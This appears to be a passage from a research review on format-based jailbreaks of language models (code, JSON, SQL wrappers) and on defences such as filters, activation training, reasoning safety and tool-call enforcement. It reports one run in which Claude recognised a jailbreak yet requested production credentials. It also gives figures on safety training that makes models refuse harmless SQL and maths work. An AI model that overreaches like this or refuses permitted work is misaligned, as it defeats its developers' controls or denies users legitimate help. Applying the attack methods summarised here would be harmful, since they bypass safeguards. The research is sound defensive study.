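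Plain claims of permission may work well for hacking requests but poorly for many of the requests in AdvBench or HarmBench. Testing a server for weaknesses is legal with the owner's consent and usually a crime without it, so a claim of permission bears directly on whether a model should help. Such a claim would be a much weaker argument for help with a chemical weapon.

The logs also don't rule out an effect of code. These attackers were already using programming tools, working with source files and commands, and wanted programs as output. That setting may have supplied a task cue and an output demand without the attackers trying to add them. To find out whether it affected refusals, researchers would have to send the same requests, with the same claims of permission, to the same models in an ordinary chat.

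Skilled attackers facing stronger safeguards seem to choose other methods. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) examined 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced testers who had attacked deployed safeguards. Nineteen used ciphers, and the other nine used role-play, prompt injection or added suffixes. Ciphers conceal a request, which the attackers in the Talos logs apparently didn't need to do. The two collections involve different attackers and different safeguards, so neither shows how people jailbreak models in general.

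### What developers publish

Developers could answer some of these questions with their own test results, since they know how many attempts failed and which safeguards were active. In their main public claims, however, they treat jailbreaks as a single category. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including in longer interactions, based on offline tests and attacks by internal and external testers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* has one section on jailbreaks and another on prompt injection, with no separate headings for formats.

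Anthropic reported finding no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Claude Fable 5.1, which does not rule out less serious ones. Fable 5.1 runs with classifiers that Anthropic has set cautiously enough to block some harmless requests, so the result reflects those classifiers as well as the model's own refusals.

An overall attack success rate can hide large differences between formats, such as the gap between JSON and SQL that StructTransform found on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Cisco's *Proprietary problems* (2026) proposes that developers publish attack success rates by "strategy family" with every model release, and check for regressions in the most successful attacks before deployment. Cisco, like HiddenLayer, sells AI security products, but the proposal would make both vendors' and developers' claims easier to check. Outside evaluators already group attacks similarly. *Measuring the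 Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with four families of automated attack and 7,826 harmful requests. The same five judge models checked every apparent success, and at least four had to agree.

Breaking down jailbreak success rates by family would help show how format affects refusals only if developers separated prompts that merely change the syntax from prompts that also add role-play, encoding or rules against refusing. Developers could class Policy Puppetry, for instance, as role-play, encoding or structured format, and their choice would change the success rate of the family they chose.

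## What tests of defences show

Defences can also be used to test the five explanations. Each defence changes something specific, such as the training data, the prompt or the model's activations. If the model starts refusing again, whatever the defence changed was probably involved in the loss of refusals. This evidence is weaker when the defence would stop a harmful answer whatever its cause, and it can mislead if the defence also blocks harmless requests.

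### Training on the attack's own prompts

If models refuse less often in code only because their safety training lacks code, adding code examples should fix the problem. Liang and colleagues tried this on Llama-3-8B. They turned each of 50 harmful requests into ten CodeMimicry prompts, added 100 harmless code samples and fine-tuned the model on the mixture. They then attacked it with new prompts based on 50 other requests. The attack success rate fell from 90% to 62%, or 31 of the 50 requests.

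That is a poor result for coverage as a remedy, but the repair was small. The 500 training prompts contained only 50 different requests, and the researchers used LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. Varied safety examples worked much better in the grammar experiment by Klerings and colleagues, although changing the grammar is a much simpler attack than CodeMimicry.

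Yoosuf and colleagues doubt that developers can fix these weaknesses one format at a time. Because Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted attacks written in JSON far better than those in SQL, they conclude that safety training would have to include each format separately, and perhaps each combination of a format with role-play or encoding. Language models can invent new syntaxes on request, so training could never include every format.

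### Training on many forms of one request

Developers may not need a complete list of wrappers. Wu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Intent, Not Form*, put 250 harmful and 500 harmless requests into the same seven kinds of wrapper, so a model trained on both sets can't use the wrapper to decide whether to refuse. Each training answer for a wrapped request restated the plain request before refusing or helping.

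The researchers removed parts of this recipe to see which mattered. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B on harmful requests in five rewritten forms and on harmless requests that look harmful.

| Training data | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 22.1% | 25.7% |
| Harmful requests only | 38.7% | 65.6% |
| With plain harmless requests | 40.8% | 72.7% |
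| With wrapped harmless requests | 43.6% | 76.0% |
| With plain harmless requests and restatement | 47.5% | 52.9% |
| With wrapped harmless requests and restatement | 63.6% | 69.7% |

Harmful examples alone raised refusals by about 17 percentage points. The full recipe used the same harmful requests and raised refusals by another 25 points. The order of training also mattered. A model whose second stage of training used the wrapped harmful requests and plain harmless ones refused 63.7% of the harmful requests. When the researchers swapped the two stages, the model refused only 22.2%, about the same as with no extra training. The forms in the safety data therefore only partly determine what a model learns to refuse.

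The two-stage version also reduced the average success rate of 15 kinds of attack that its training had not covered, from 47.2% to 9.7% across three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Refusals can therefore carry over to new forms, which is consistent with mismatched generalization if the training is varied enough. An average over 15 attacks doesn't show how well refusals would carry over to SQL or code in particular.

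Wu and colleagues also tried training for consistency directly. At the point where the model is about to refuse or help, they subtract its highest score for a word that begins an answer from its highest score for a word that begins a refusal. A positive result, *s*, means that the model leans towards refusing. They take three forms of the same request and add two penalties to the usual training objective:

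- variance penalty = the average of (*s* − mean of *s*)²
- anchor penalty = max(0, *m* − mean of *s*) for a harmful request, or max(0, *m* + mean of *s*) for a harmless one

Here *m* is a margin that the researchers choose. Suppose the bread model scores 4 for a bread request in prose, 1 in YAML and −2 in Python. The mean is 1, so the variance penalty is (9 + 0 + 9) / 3 = 6. With a margin of 5, the anchor penalty is 4. Training lowers the variance penalty by bringing the three scores together and lowers the anchor penalty by raising their average.

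With this method, Qwen refused 46.7% of the harmful requests and 17.4% of the harmless ones, fewer than before training. Llama-3.1-8B improved less. It refused 42.2% of the harmful requests, up from 30.5%, but also 38.9% of the harmless ones, up from 30.9%.

### Filters that look for intent

Liang and colleagues tested three external filters against CodeMimicry on all eight of their target models.

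| Filter | What it checks | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 90–100% |
| Perplexity filter | How predictable the prompt is | 84–100% |
| Llama Guard | Whether the prompt and answer fall into a category of harm | 76–92% |
| SelfDefend | Whether the request has a harmful part or purpose | 4–14% |

Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. If the model gives every token a probability of one in four, the perplexity is 4, and lower probabilities make it higher. A perplexity filter blocks prompts above a threshold. This works against attacks that append strings of random-looking characters, but CodeMimicry produces orderly code, so most of its prompts pass. The filter's failure does little to explain why models answer them.

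Llama Guard, from Meta, is a language model trained to label text as safe or unsafe. It missed most of the attacks, even though the researchers gave it both the prompt and the target model's answer, which contained the harmful content. Because Llama Guard doesn't have to complete the program, its errors are easier to explain by concealment or mismatched generalization than by a task cue or an output demand. The harmful code may be disguised or unlike the filter's training examples. Some of the errors may also be unrelated to code, since a version of Llama Guard agreed with human experts on only 77% of 300 examples from an earlier study.

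SelfDefend sends the request to a second language model, which looks for a harmful part or purpose instead of answering. This check should still work when the format changes, because rewriting a request in Python doesn't change its purpose. Once the second model has stated that purpose in plain words, it can judge an ordinary sentence, where safety training is strongest.

GPT-4o was both the checker and one of the targets in this test. CodeMimicry succeeded on 90% of requests to GPT-4o alone, but on only 12% when GPT-4o also checked the prompts, so the model could recognise most of these attacks when its task was to look for harm. This is evidence against a strong version of concealment, in which the disguise makes the harm impossible to detect. The result fits the task-cue and output-demand explanations, because the checking model isn't asked to finish a program. It also fits mismatched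 generalization, because the checking model makes its decision in prose.

The test has no results for harmless code, and a filter that blocked every unfinished program would have stopped the attack completely. Wu and colleagues tested a related defence, Intention Analysis, which prompts the model to identify the purpose of a request before answering. It increased refusals of harmless requests more than refusals of harmful ones. Refusals of harmful requests rose from 22.1% to 43.2% on Qwen and from 30.5% to 60.6% on Llama, while refusals of harmless ones rose from 25.7% to 64.1% on Qwen and from 30.9% to 83.0% on Llama. Asking about intent may simply have made both models more likely to treat any request as harmful.

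### Removing code comments

CodeMimicry puts much of its request into comments and docstrings, the notes that programmers write in ordinary language inside a program. For this attack and two other code-based ones, Liang and colleagues automatically deleted these notes before the prompt reached the model.

| Target model | CodeMimicry | CodeAttack | CodeChameleon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90% → 20% | 36% → 8% | 94% → 34% |
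| Llama-3.1-70B | 96% → 22% | 62% → 2% | 48% → 40% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98% → 26% | 44% → 0% | 80% → 58% |

The prompts were still code without their comments, so code syntax alone can't account for most of CodeMimicry's success. It is less clear whether concealment explains it. The comments describe the harmful task in innocent terms, so deleting them may have removed a disguise that had kept the model from refusing. But the comments also specify what to write, and without them the model may have completed a harmless program. More refusals would suggest the first explanation, and more harmless programs the second, but the researchers report only the attack success rate.

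CodeChameleon, which encrypts the request, kept most of its success on the two Llama models. Deleting comments would also be awkward in a coding assistant, because programmers use comments to explain what they want.

### Training on internal states

Circuit Breakers, a training method from 2024, changes a model's activations when it processes harmful answers. Its developers recorded those activations, then trained the model to move away from them while keeping its activations for harmless text close to the originals. When the trained model begins to write something harmful, it tends to refuse or produce nonsense. Because the method acts on the harmful answer, the format of the request should matter less.

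The published results appear to conflict. Liang and colleagues found that, on Llama-3-8B, Circuit Breakers cut CodeMimicry's success rate from 90% to 8%, while a related method, Representation Bending, cut it to 38%. Yoosuf and colleagues tested Circuit Breakers on the same base model and reported that most of the defences in their benchmark failed.

The results differ partly because the tests count successes differently. CodeMimicry is a single attack in one kind of format, while the StructTransform benchmark counts a success if any of its eight forms of a request works. If each form independently worked on 8% of requests, at least one would work on 1 − 0.92^8, or about 49%. The same defence could therefore have an attack success rate of 8% on one test and 49% on the other.

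That doesn't explain the whole difference. Yoosuf and colleagues report that at least one format worked on 90% or more of requests to the models based on Llama-3-8B. If eight formats were equally effective and independent, each would need a success rate of about 25% to reach 90% together. Some of their formats, which include an invented syntax, may therefore get past Circuit Breakers more often than CodeMimicry does. The tests also used different requests and different judges.

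The benchmark shows that a weak model can easily look well defended. Attacks that combined a structured format with a difficult encoding never succeeded on the Llama-3-8B models because the models couldn't handle the encoding. The 90% figure comes from a second version with a simpler encoding. Latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's activations during training so that it learns to behave safely despite the disturbance, held up better than expected against this simpler encoding.

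The 8% result suggests that harmful code and harmful prose produce similar activations while the model is writing the answer, since otherwise the training would not have carried over. This fits Chua and colleagues' finding that signals of harm partly return once a model begins to answer a CodeAttack prompt. Liang and colleagues also found that the training moved activations for previously successful prompts closer to those for refused prompts before the answer began.

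### Reasoning before answering

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which gives them a chance to restate a disguised request. Liang and colleagues tested two safety methods on an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. SafeChain fine-tunes the model on examples of safe reasoning followed by safe answers. Safepath trains it to begin its reasoning about harmful requests with a short statement about safety. The table compares CodeMimicry with two automated attacks that use ordinary prose.

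| Attack | No added defence | SafeChain | Safepath |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeMimicry | 92% | 94% | 42% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo (prose) | 90% | 86% | 4% |
| PAIR (prose) | 82% | 64% | 8% |

Safepath nearly stopped the prose attacks, but CodeMimicry still succeeded 42% of the time. All three attacks had worked well on the undefended model, so CodeMimicry's initial strength does not fully explain the gap. Mismatched generalization would produce such a gap if the defence carried over only partly from prose to code. But CodeMimicry also includes wording that discourages refusal, which may have helped it against Safepath.

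OpenAI's o1, which also reasons about safety rules, did better than most models in the StructTransform benchmark, but at least one of the four attacks tried on it succeeded for more than three-quarters of requests. Yoosuf and colleagues chose those attacks by how well they worked on Claude, so attacks chosen for o1 might have succeeded more often.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) reports that OpenAI has since moved from refusal training, used for o3, to training that focuses on whether the output is safe, used for GPT-5 Thinking. Because the newer training focuses on the output, the format of a request should matter less. OpenAI trained two experimental models that differ only in this part of their safety training. Sending both the same harmful requests in prose and in JSON would test this prediction directly.

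### Reminders and enforcement for tool calls

Both groups that compared written refusals with tool calls also tested safety reminders in the system prompt. Cartagena and Teixeira reminded the model to check that an action was authorised, to leave sensitive personal data alone unless it had explicit permission, and to explain any refusal instead of calling a tool. The table compares the neutral system prompt with and without this reminder.

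| Model | Forbidden call attempted, neutral | Forbidden call attempted, reminder | Data revealed, neutral | Data revealed, reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20% | 5% | 11% | 1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 69% | 27% | 46% | 19% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 67% | 43% | 48% | 33% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 79% | 62% | 42% | 32% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 70% | 36% | 46% | 22% |
| GLM-4.7 | 77% | 40% | 57% | 31% |

Gupta and colleagues tested whether a reminder reduced conditioned divergence, the rate of unsafe calls for requests that a model refused in chat. The rate fell from 25% to 3% for Gemma-3-27B, from 37% to 11% for Llama-3.1-70B, from 63% to 39% for Qwen3-14B and from 8% to 4% for Command R 7B. It barely changed for Mistral-7B (25% to 23%).

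The tools and the format of the calls stayed the same, so these models could avoid forbidden calls in that format. But the reminder may have done more than restore a lost refusal. Many of the requests involved confidential records, and a rule about permission gives the model new information about what its developer wants. Some of the improvement came from the models using tools less. DeepSeek avoided forbidden calls in 38% of runs with the reminder, up from 21%. Among runs in which it called any tool, the figure rose only from 14% to 19%.

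Pushing activations towards refusal had a similar drawback. When Gupta and colleagues did this to Qwen, the share of harmful prompts that led to an unsafe tool call fell from 54% to 24%, but the share of harmless prompts that led to a tool call also fell, from 66% to 48%. In Mistral and Llama, a push strong enough to remove nearly all unsafe calls also removed 87–90% of harmless ones. A gentler push on Mistral lowered unsafe calls from 27% to 17% without reducing harmless tool use.

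Cartagena and Teixeira also tested runtime enforcement, in which a separate program blocks forbidden calls and removes personal data from tool results. Under the neutral prompt, it reduced leaks of personal data in all six models, from 6 percentage points for Claude to 31 for GLM-4.7. It had no detectable effect on how often the models attempted forbidden calls, though the test could have missed a change of less than about 10 points. The program applies the same rules whatever led the model to make a call, so it doesn't depend on the model recognising harm in an unfamiliar format, but it also can't help to choose between the explanations.

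It also works when a model recognises the harm and goes ahead, which concealment can't explain. A rough keyword analysis put 222 of Claude's 254 unsafe runs in this category. In another run, Claude identified the prompt as a jailbreak in its reasoning but then requested four sets of production credentials, on the grounds that the access controls would handle any missing permission. Enforcement blocked those calls.

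### The cost to harmless requests

Safety training can make models refuse harmless database work. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) took two models from which other developers had removed most refusals and fine-tuned them to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones helpfully. In one version of the training data, the harmless requests came from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions. In the other, GPT-4o created them by removing the harmful part of each harmful request. For the bread model, "print the ingredients for a white loaf" might become "print the ingredients for a soup".

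| Model | Harmless training data | Harmless SQL prompts refused | Harmless maths problems refused | Harmful requests not refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Before training | 0.8% | 0% | 85.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | General | 99.1% | 95.8% | 1.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | Matched | 5.4% | 1.0% | 8.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Before training | 0% | 0% | 90.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | General | 74.1% | 30.4% | 0.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Matched | 0.8% | 0% | 4.9% |

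The matched set had only 248 examples, compared with about 22,000 in the general one, but it prevented nearly all the unnecessary refusals of SQL and maths. However, the models also failed to refuse a somewhat larger share of harmful requests. Xue and colleagues suggest that models learn to associate refusal with the harmless wording around a harmful request. SQL may be especially vulnerable because "drop", "inject" and "execute" have routine technical uses but sound dangerous in other settings. Qwen's results fit this explanation better than Llama's. Qwen refused SQL more than twice as often as maths, while Llama refused nearly all the maths problems as well.

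A developer who adds harmful SQL requests to the safety data also needs to add harmless ones. Otherwise the model may learn to refuse SQL requests in general.

The wording of refusals in the training data also affects what a model refuses. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, compared training on refusals that began with a stock apology and training on refusals that gave only the reasons. With reasons alone, Llama-3.1-8B answered 71% of the harmless but alarming-looking prompts in one test, up from 39%. It still answered only 2% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, but its rate on a second harmful set rose from 2% to 6%. All these prompts were in ordinary prose rather than structured formats.

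The training method also affects how often a model refuses harmless prompts. When Xue and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead of fine-tuning, the same Llama model refused only 2.1% of harmless SQL prompts, even with the general data. It still refused 98.5% of harmless prompts chosen because they resemble harmful ones.
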